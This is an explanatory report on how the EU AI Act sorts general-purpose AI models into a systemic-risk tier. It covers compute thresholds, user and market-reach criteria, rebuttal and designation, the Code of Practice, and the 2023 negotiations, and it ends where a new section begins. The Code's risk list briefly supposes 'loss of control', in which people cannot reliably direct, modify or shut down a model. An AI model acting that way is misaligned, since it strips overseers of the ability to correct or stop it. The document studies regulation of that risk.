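# Systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose AI models: compute, users or market reach

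## What general-purpose AI models are and how EU law classifies them

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are models that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer such models in the EU. The duties are heavier for models that carry systemic risk, which roughly means that they could do harm on the scale of a whole society. The Act identifies these models mainly by how much computation went into training them. The number of users and market reach also count, but much less.

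When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, it classified AI by the danger of particular uses, from those it wanted to ban to those it would barely regulate. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The finished Act, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. That distinction makes some sense, because a model that can draft a contract, write software and explain a chemistry paper has no single use to classify.

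### Model, system and provider

When a person types a question into ChatGPT, a GPT model developed by the American company OpenAI produces the answer. The GPT model is the general-purpose AI model, and ChatGPT, which includes the chat window, accounts and settings, is an AI system. If a small firm sells an app for learning Spanish and pays OpenAI to run its pupils' sentences through the same GPT model, the app is a second AI system built on that one model.

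The European Commission bases this distinction on recital 97 of the Act (recitals are the explanatory passages before a law's articles). A model is an essential component of a system, but it becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. AI agents, programs that carry out actions as well as answer questions, have no separate category and are typically systems containing at least one general-purpose model.

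The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*, requires "significant generality", competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and suitability for building into many other products. It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. The definition has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission supplied one in its guidelines. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable values it learns, typically takes about that much computation. Because the definition depends on generality, a model may be too narrow to qualify despite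 exceeding the threshold, or general enough to qualify without reaching it. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow its own interpretation when enforcing the Act.

The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. This applies whether or not it charges for the model, according to the definition in the annotated edition of the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation. In the example, OpenAI is the provider of the GPT model, and the Spanish firm is the provider only of its app. Under the Commission's guidelines, the firm would become a model provider if it trained the model further on its own lessons, but only if that training used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.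 Very few app makers will come close to that threshold. The European Commission also explains in its questions and answers on the Act that not every stage in a model's development produces a new model for legal purposes.

"Placing on the market" covers downloads, cloud services and access through an API (a connection that lets one company's software use another's). A company also places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own product, or runs it internally for a process essential to a service it sells, even if it never sells the model separately.

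These distinctions complicate counting a model's users. OpenAI can count the people who open ChatGPT, but that count leaves out the pupils who use the Spanish app, which runs on the same model.

### FLOP, and what a threshold does in law

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. People often confuse this total with a computer's speed, which is the number of steps it performs per second.

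The most important figure in the AI Act is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second without pause would take about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would take eleven or twelve days. A real training run takes longer because chips are idle part of the time until data arrives, but the calculation gives a rough idea of the kind of company that can reach the figure.

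A legal threshold is a measured value with a legal consequence. Crossing it may create a presumption, which means the law draws a conclusion from the number. If the presumption is rebuttable, the company may try to prove the opposite. Crossing a threshold may also create a duty to notify an authority, or it may only help an authority justify a designation, a decision that places a named model in a higher tier. Under the AI Act, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption and a duty to notify. The Act also has a threshold of 10,000 business users, but reaching it only settles one of the criteria that the Commission considers before it designates a model.

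### The two routes into the systemic-risk tier

Under the classification rule in Article 51, a model can enter the systemic-risk tier in two ways. This description follows the European Commission's online edition, *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

One way a model enters the systemic-risk tier is by having high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. In principle regulators establish this with technical tools, including benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), but in practice they use compute as a proxy. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Discussions of the "10^25 rule" tend to overlook that compute is only evidence of these capabilities, which are the actual legal test.

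The European Commission's *Recital 111* gives the legislators' reasons for using compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. When the Act entered into force, compute was one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do. The full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release, but a developer can add up the compute beforehand. The total includes compute used for anything the developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, including the initial training run, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning.

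The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts set up under the Act. The word "impact" allows the Commission to consider a model's reach. Recital 111 goes further than the article by naming significant market impact through reach, alongside high capability, as a reason to consider a model systemic. But recitals only explain the Act's provisions, and under Article 51 a model with modest capabilities and a very large number of users stays in the ordinary tier unless the Commission designates it.

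### Notification, rebuttal and review

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider whose model meets the capability condition to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The second trigger matters for long training runs, since a developer that has planned a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows well before training ends that the model will meet the condition. If a provider fails to notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model some other way, it may designate the model as posing systemic risk.

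The provider can contest the classification, but must send its arguments with the notification. It bears the burden of proving, with substantiated arguments, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. If it fails, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider can argue either that the model lacks the capabilities expected from its compute or that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason.

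A provider cannot delay the heavier duties by arguing against its model's classification. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the compute threshold. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. A cautious provider will therefore comply while the Commission decides.

Providers of models that enter the tier by designation have a different remedy: they can ask the Commission for a reassessment. They must wait at least six months after the decision and give detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, they must wait another six months before asking again.

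Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary, and may add benchmarks and indicators. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary law that adjusts details without reopening the whole Act. The compute threshold is "currently under review", according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 52(4) contains a separate power to specify and update the designation criteria, which is the more likely route to a threshold based on users. There is little sign of the Commission using it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the things to set aside.

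It is unclear whether the Commission has ever used its power to designate a model as having systemic risk. Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to trade secrets. The Commission's own pages on Articles 51 and 52 link to no such list and to no designation decision. These may still exist, but there is no officially confirmed case that shows how the Commission weighs the criteria.

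### The Annex XIII criteria

The criteria for designation stand in an annex to the Act. In the order that Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives, the Commission must take into account:

- (a) how many parameters the model has;
- (b) how good or how large its training data set is, measured for example in tokens (the word fragments into which text is cut for training);
- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or by way of other variables such as estimated cost, time or energy consumption;
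- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text to text or text to image, the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each, and special types of data such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
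- (f) whether it has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the law presumes once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Points (a) to (e) of the annex describe the model and how its developer made it. Only (f) and (g) concern who uses it. Point (f) sets a figure, but (g), which covers end-users, does not, so the Commission decides how much weight to give ten million registered users or a hundred million. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", and the annex assigns no weights and sets no minimum number of criteria. The Commission therefore has wide discretion, and a provider whose model is popular but otherwise unremarkable has little basis for predicting how it will be classified.

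### What each tier requires

All providers of general-purpose models start from the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*. They must keep technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model, such as the one behind the Spanish app, enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of their training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

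Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they publish the weights (the learned parameters), the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models classified as posing systemic risk, so classification adds more duties for an open-source developer than for a closed competitor.

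The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out the further duties that apply to providers of models in the upper tier. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware that holds it against theft and attack. Because these duties are the same for every model in the tier, a model that the Commission designated for its reach would face the same ones as a model that crossed 10^25 FLOP, even though several of them, especially security against theft, make most sense for a model whose capabilities make it dangerous.

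The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail that Article 55 leaves out. Independent experts wrote it, signing it is voluntary, and the Commission and the member states have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. For example, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign responsibility within the company for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

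The Code carries less legal weight than harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. Only those standards create a presumption that a provider complies, and European Parliament Research noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Companies that do not adhere to the Code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

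### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the duties applied, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. The model rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Providers that had a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law amending the AI Act, did not change Articles 51 to 53.

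The Commission can now demand information, access a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and refusing an information request is enough on its own to incur one, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission presents these powers as a fallback, and says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that technical compliance dialogues with the companies are still its "first tool of choice".

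The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access for an evaluation to include source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law.

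The AI Office soon used the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers in the systemic-risk tier received extra questions about Article 55.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the Office has little power over the definitions it relies on for enforcement, because providers still partly decide by their own criteria what counts as "frontier" and when a safety test is conclusive. Access may not fully solve this problem. The objection applies most strongly to the capability test in Article 51, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. It applies less to a fixed number of operations, although the regulator still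 starts from the provider's own calculation.

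## What "systemic risk" means

Under the AI Act, the Commission uses the definition of systemic risk to decide which models belong in the upper tier, and providers of those models use it to work out which risks they must assess and reduce. The definition is in point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3*. Even read together with the recitals, it does not settle whether a model can pose systemic risk merely because very many people use it.

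### The definition, clause by clause

The Act defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so both an unlikely disaster and a frequent but modest harm can be large risks.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The most advanced models set the standard for these capabilities, so the standard rises as those models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that there is no fixed level. A model could meet the standard in 2026 while an equally capable one released in 2028 did not, although both could do the same damage.

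The Act does not define "specific to". The more sensible reading is that a risk qualifies if the most advanced capabilities make it substantially worse. A strict reading would include only risks that weaker models could not create at all. Hardly any risk would then qualify, since people wrote computer viruses and spread political lies long before chatbots existed.

The next clause is "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach". "Their" is plural, so it cannot refer to "a risk" and presumably refers to the models. The Act does not define "reach". However one reads the clause, it adds to the preceding requirement about capabilities, and nothing in the sentence makes reach a substitute for them.

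Under this sentence, a risk can have a significant impact on the market either because the models are widely used or "due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, public security, people's health or safety, or society as a whole. Reasonably foreseeable harm is enough, so the Commission does not have to wait for an accident. Taken literally, the sentence would, oddly, count damage to an election only through its effect on the market.

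Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the chain of companies from the model's developer to the businesses building products on it. The word "can" means that the possibility is enough. For example, if the model behind the Spanish-learning app had a flaw that made it reveal other people's messages, every other app that ran on the same model could inherit the flaw.

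### What the recitals add

The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. None of these examples depends on an effect on the market. According to the recital, systemic risks increase "with model capabilities and model reach".

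That phrase may not mean that reach alone can make a model systemic, since reach could enlarge a risk that has another origin. The same passage lists other influences on systemic risk, such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. It would be odd to argue that access to tools is enough to make a weak model systemic.

Recital 111 goes further and is harder to follow. In the European Commission's online edition, its key sentence starts from the premise that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities" and concludes that a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". A model can therefore qualify because of its reach, even though the premise mentions only capabilities. The recital also suggests that thresholds could take into account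 how many users a model may affect.

### Is wide use enough?

There are two ways to read these texts. On the reach reading, a widely used model with ordinary capabilities can pose systemic risk. On the capability reading, the risk must come from frontier capabilities (those of the most advanced models), and reach only helps to show that the risk's impact is significant.

The reach reading has support beyond the "or" in recital 111. The designation power in Article 51 covers "capabilities or an impact", and its criteria include numbers of business users and end-users, which would be odd criteria if only capabilities mattered. The European Commission has also explained, citing Article 3(65), that systemic risks come from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". Elsewhere it describes the upper tier as "the most advanced or most impactful" models. In *General-Purpose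 AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) conclude that the law allows regulators to consider reach.

The reach reading is hard to reconcile with the definition, which includes the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities". A recital can help explain that phrase but cannot remove it. The reading also creates a practical difficulty. Article 55 requires providers in the upper tier to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but a model without high-impact capabilities has, by definition, no risks specific to them. A provider that entered the tier because of such a model's reach would therefore have no systemic risks to assess.

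The capability reading avoids this problem, and the European Commission mostly follows it in the guidelines. The Commission describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, and gives this as the reason a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider does not have to show that few people use the model.

But the capability reading makes the words "or an impact" in Article 51 almost redundant. If every systemic risk must come from frontier capabilities, any model that the Commission could designate for its impact would already be in the tier because of its capabilities. EU lawyers are wary of interpretations that make part of a law pointless, under a principle known as *effet utile*. Under the guidelines, the Commission may also accept a provider's arguments, remove a model from the tier, and later designate the same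 model using the Annex XIII criteria. It would seem to have little need for that option if a lack of frontier capabilities always kept a model out of the tier.

One might reconcile the texts by reading "specific to the high-impact capabilities" as a description of a kind of risk. A model slightly behind the best might give attackers nearly the same help and have far more users. Its wide use would then make up for a small shortfall in capability, and "or an impact" would have a purpose. This compromise seems workable, but it would cover only models near the frontier, not a popular, middling chatbot whose main fault is bias.

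In an October 2026 report on the Code of Practice, the European Commission published a legal analysis that uses three common methods of interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law, and the purpose of the provision. For Article 3(65), the ordinary meaning supports the capability reading, while the surrounding law, especially Article 51, supports the reach reading. The purpose does not settle which reading is correct, because the legislators were plainly worried about both dangerous capabilities and risks to democratic processes.

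The capability reading better explains what systemic risk is, although the Commission's power to designate models fits the reach reading better. If the Commission designated an unexceptional model because it was popular, the provider would have a respectable case against the decision until the Court of Justice settles the conflict.

### The risks in the Code of Practice

The final Code of Practice largely follows the capability reading. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, providers that sign the chapter must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

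- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop or obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** a model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
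- **Harmful manipulation:** a model could enable someone to distort beliefs or behaviour strategically, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting of large populations or important decision-makers.

The descriptions of the weapons and cyber risks include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. This fits the looser meaning of "specific to", under which a risk can qualify when advanced models make an old danger much worse. For each of the four risks, the provider must also define levels of risk by what the model can do. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable.

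The provider has to search for those other risks itself. It first lists the potentially systemic risks that could come from its model, under five headings that match the definition: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It uses general research, what it knows about its own and similar models (including incidents and near misses), and any relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

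The Code gives reach a secondary role in its account of the nature of systemic risks. The three "essential" characteristics, which repeat the definition, are that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the value chain. Growth with a model's reach is only a "contributing" characteristic, alongside others such as speed and the difficulty of undoing the harm. A provider must therefore treat wide use as strengthening the case that a risk is systemic, but wide use cannot replace the link to high-impact capabilities. The Code also lists the numbers of business users and end-users, including people who use the model through another company's product, among the possible sources of risk.

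Democratic processes and non-discrimination are among the examples that the provider must draw on when compiling its list, but neither is one of the four specified risks. Harmful manipulation, which is one of the four, partly covers both, because its description includes the risk that manipulative capabilities could undermine democratic processes and allow exploitation based on protected characteristics. The Code also lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that could give rise to systemic risk.

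A chatbot might describe one party's policies a little more warmly than another's because of a bias in its training data. If nobody is using it to distort beliefs strategically, this may well not count as harmful manipulation. The provider would have to consider the risk to democratic processes, but could then drop it because much weaker models have the same bias. That would be a reasonable application of the Code, but millions of voters would still get slightly slanted answers, which might be what worries an election authority most.

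In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the chapter defended their focus on capabilities. They called the link to the most advanced models the "core component" of the definition. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the heavier duties, and they asked the Commission to state clearly in its enforcement priorities that those duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Their request suggests that the law does not already make this clear. The Code cannot settle the question, because it applies only to models already in the upper tier and the Act's definitions prevail over its own.

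### Systemic risk on platforms and in finance

EU law uses the same term differently for online platforms. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess four groups of systemic risks, which cover illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and a group that includes public health, the protection of minors and people's well-being. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act never defines the term. Listing risks without defining the term avoids the argument over capabilities. One of these platforms must consider its effect on elections even if it ranks posts simply by counting clicks.

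The term has an older, narrower meaning in finance. Suppose a bank fails and cannot repay other banks. Those banks sell assets to raise cash, prices fall, and institutions that never dealt with the first bank get into trouble. The danger comes from the connections between institutions. Carey quotes a definition by Kaufman and Scott, who distinguish breakdowns "in an entire system" from breakdowns in individual parts and add that the parts tend to fail together. EU financial law similarly refers to a disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy.

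The AI Act's phrase about the value chain resembles this, but the mechanism is different. In finance, one institution's failure causes the next, whereas a flaw in an AI model passes directly to all the products that contain it, even if those products don't depend on one another. Recital 110 does mention events that set off a chain reaction across a city, a field of activity or a community, and cascading effects are another "contributing" characteristic in the Code, but neither makes a cascade necessary for a risk to be systemic.

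Carey argues that the Act has stretched the concept of systemic risk so far that it no longer provides legal certainty. Financial systemic risk concerns failures within a system of institutions, whereas the risks of general-purpose models also come from their interaction with society. Many of these risks are speculative and hard to quantify, and Carey objects that the Act largely lets the companies it regulates decide which ones count as systemic. The final Code partly addresses this objection by specifying four risks that every signatory must include. Providers still make the initial decision about whether other risks are systemic, including most harm to democratic processes.

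### Three invented cases

**A mediocre model with 100 million users.** Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a language model, a tenth of the amount at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The model is weaker than the best ones, but 100 million people in the EU use it in a free messaging app. It stays in the ordinary tier on the capability reading, but the Commission may designate it on the reach reading. If nearly all the users were consumers, the Commission would have to justify that decision without much help from the 10,000-business-user presumption.

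The Commission might achieve little by designating a model because of its number of users, since the Code would direct most of the provider's attention to other matters. A provider following the Code would probably find that its model added hardly anything to the risk of biological attacks or loss of control. The risk of manipulation would be harder to dismiss, given the size of the audience. But the provider could still argue that ordinary political bias was not specific to high-impact capabilities. And if the model were less capable than one that anybody could download, the Code would exempt it from the security measures. Under a list like the one in the Digital Services Act, the effect on elections would count without any argument about capabilities.

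**A frontier model with no users.** Another company is training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and plans to release it in the EU. Nobody outside the company has used it. Its capabilities are enough under both readings. The definition does not require actual users, because foreseeable harm can count as significant impact and the risk need only be able to spread. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so the duty to notify could arise before the model existed. Under the Code, the company must also complete a full systemic-risk assessment before release. A threshold based only on users would miss this model until after its release, when people who wanted to misuse a dangerous capability might already have access to it.

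The definition of a general-purpose model excludes pre-release research models, so a laboratory could keep an extremely capable model for research alone and remain outside these rules, even though someone could steal the model or its developers could lose control of it. The exclusion would no longer apply if the laboratory used the model in a process essential to a service it sold in the EU. The rules depend on a connection to the EU market, which can exist even if nobody outside the laboratory uses the model.

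**A model that only power-grid operators use** would probably be too narrow to count as a general-purpose model if its developer trained it solely to predict loads and flows on the grid, however much compute the training took. The guidelines give a similar example of a model for physical systems. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models would then not apply, though its separate rules for high-risk systems could cover a product that used the model as a safety component in the electricity supply.

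Suppose instead that it is a general-purpose language model, well below the frontier, which forty grid operators use to interpret alarms and recommend what to switch off. It has perhaps a few thousand users. An error common to all forty control rooms could black out several countries, and the failure of one line could overload the next, much as one bank's failure endangers another. Of the invented cases, this is the closest to systemic risk in the financial sense, and recital 110 mentions the disruption of critical sectors. Yet the capability reading excludes the model, as would a reach reading based on user numbers. Röttger and colleagues recognise use in critical settings as another possible meaning of reach, but leave it out of their proposal. The Commission could try to designate the model for its "impact", but it would have to explain why forty customers were enough when the annex has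 a criterion for the number of users and none for how much depends on them.

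## How models can be divided into tiers

No single number would identify all three of these invented models. A legislator who wants a higher tier has to decide what to measure, as well as less obvious things such as how to combine the measurements and how a model can leave the tier.

### The choices

Bommasani's *Drawing Lines*, a November 2023 essay from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, describes how governments can sort models by their developer, the resources that went into them, their performance in tests, or their effect on society. ("Foundation model" was the usual term in 2023 for roughly what the AI Act now calls a general-purpose AI model.) Compute is a resource, while users and market reach are rough measures of effect.

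A law can classify models, services or companies, and the choice tends to go with what the law measures. Training compute is a property of a model such as GPT-4, while the number of end-users fits more naturally with a service such as ChatGPT, and revenue with a company such as OpenAI. If a law classified companies by revenue alone, OpenAI's smallest model would carry the same duties as its largest. Bommasani rejects the use of company characteristics altogether, because startups built some of the most influential models of 2023, while a large company might face heavy duties for a narrow model built for one part of its business.

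A law can rank models on a single scale, as income tax does with people, or on several scales with different duties on each. Several scales suit AI fairly well, since a popular model may need checks for political bias more than protection against theft. But they are harder to follow, and a company that ranks high on two of them may have to do much the same paperwork twice.

If a tier has more than one criterion, the models it covers depend on whether the law joins the criteria with "and" or "or". Suppose the criteria are 10^25 FLOP of training compute and 45 million users. With "and", the tier excludes both an unreleased frontier model, because it has no users, and a popular but mediocre chatbot, because its training took too little compute. With "or", the tier includes both and gives them the same duties, although one qualifies through compute and the other through users. A legislator will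 prefer "and" if they mostly fear burdening harmless companies, and "or" if they mostly fear missing a dangerous model.

With a fixed threshold, a developer knows in advance whether its model will qualify, but more and more models cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper. A threshold relative to the frontier keeps the tier small, but a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until its rivals release theirs. The AI Act combines the two, using a relative legal test and a fixed figure of 10^25 as evidence. Bommasani describes a third possibility using the example of the US income tax, whose brackets move by a formula tied to consumer prices. None of the AI laws discussed here has such a formula, so somebody has to decide to change the number.

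A model can enter a tier automatically, or an authority can designate it. Automatic entry is quick and leaves little to argue about. Designation lets the authority consider factors that can't be quantified, but it requires staff, evidence and some willingness to face a lawsuit.

How a model leaves a tier also depends on what the tier measures. A service or company can drop out of a tier based on users or revenue if those numbers fall. The compute used to build a model never decreases, so a model that crosses a compute threshold stays in the tier until someone raises the threshold or, as the AI Act allows, the provider persuades the authority that the model doesn't belong there.

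### The AI Act negotiations of 2023

The EU's negotiators worked through most of these options in a few months. In June 2023 the European Parliament had proposed duties for all foundation models, whatever their risk. The Council had concentrated on general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. By late October the two sides seemed close to agreeing on tiers, according to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

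The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed an early three-tier design in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published on 27 September 2023. The lowest tier contains generative AI systems from more than 400 providers. The middle tier contains "Type-I" models from about 14 providers, and the top tier contains cutting-edge "Type-II" models from about 10. Six companies appear in both model tiers, so the heavier duties would have reached about 18 companies. The Future Society sorted models by how general their capabilities were, without considering the number of users. It used training compute as a stand-in for generality, to be updated until better measures existed.

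### "Very capable" models and systems "at scale"

Spain held the Council's rotating presidency in autumn 2023 and negotiated for the member states. An annex to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) contains Spain's plan of 17 October, which had two upper tiers side by side, one for models and one for systems.

The first tier was for "very capable foundation models", whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art and might not yet be fully understood. A model above a compute threshold would be presumed to belong to this tier. The plan gave no figure for the threshold, but the presidency wanted it to match the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. A provider could rebut the presumption, and the future AI Office could in exceptional cases add a model below the threshold, notably after a warning from scientists.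 The presidency also suggested two other measures, the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications that companies had built on the model.

The second tier was for "general purpose AI systems at scale". A system would qualify with 10,000 registered business users, meaning developers, or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were in square brackets, which usually means that part of a draft is still open. Press reports gave the same numbers. Techzine's *AI Act takes shape* added that they were not binding, because the EU would keep the right to nominate other systems. InCyber's *AI Act towards three tiered generative AI regulation* applied them to "large-scale" models, which blurs the plan's main distinction between systems and models. The presidency would have judged ChatGPT by its users and the GPT model behind it by its compute.

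A provider above the user threshold could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption. The presidency also considered extending the duties to smaller systems if they created risks that nobody could address at the model level.

Providers in both tiers would have had to assess and reduce risks and let outside testers attack their products. Only the very capable models would also have faced regular independent audits. The plan therefore used two scales but attached largely the same duties to both. The presidency noted that it still had to work out how risk management for the model would fit with risk management for the system. The plan might have been better if it had given the systems "at scale" duties of their own, such as tests of how a chatbot answers questions about an election.

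In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google asked the negotiators to reject the "at scale" tier. It argued that the tier overlapped with the rest of the Act and that nobody had identified a risk specific to widely used systems. It also objected to using either compute or user numbers to measure risk. It wanted any extra tier to depend on how models performed in tests, much as regulators judge cars by crash tests rather than by how they are made. Google admitted that such tests were not yet well established, and proposed leaving the definitions to voluntary codes.

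The complaint about overlap was fair. The claim that nobody had identified a risk is harder to accept, at least for the plan as a whole. The presidency had mentioned harm to democratic processes through mass disinformation, although it was discussing very capable models at the time. Google would also probably have had products in both tiers, and its alternative would have given the regulated companies a large say over who belonged in the tier.

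### The revolt against binding rules

After the Spanish presidency produced a draft text on 5 November, the Council and the Parliament disagreed about who should define the most powerful models. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the Council wanted the Commission to do it in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Parliament thought the decision was too important for that and wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

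Four days later the talks nearly collapsed. At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models of any tier, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which both developed such models, feared regulation would leave them further behind American and Chinese competitors.

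The three governments circulated a joint paper on 18 November, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe a model. TechInformed reported the governments' argument that the danger comes from how people apply AI, not from the underlying technology.

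If that is right, the law can regulate each use and does not need tiers of models. The argument works reasonably well for a model that sorts job applications, where the employer knows the use and can check the results. It works less well when a fault in one model reaches hundreds of products. The small firm with the Spanish-learning app cannot retrain OpenAI's model and may not be able to find out what is wrong with it.

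The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers but softened the duties, and proposed initially measuring systemic risk by compute. It also replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the final law.

### Reach as a route of its own

For a short time, the negotiators had a text in which reach alone would have been enough. The compromise draft of 28 November, in a second note with the same title, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), had three routes into the systemic-risk tier, joined by "or":

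- the model had high-impact capabilities, which the law would presume above 10^26 FLOP;
- the model had a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the law would presume at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the AI Office decided that the model had equivalent capabilities or impact.

The rules on notification and rebuttal were much the same as in the final Act, but they applied to both thresholds. This version no longer included the threshold of 45 million end users or the separate tier for systems.

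Bommasani cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, the largest training run then publicly known. If that estimate was about right, no known model would have reached the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the business-user threshold would at first have almost entirely determined which models entered the tier.

### Two proposals from outside

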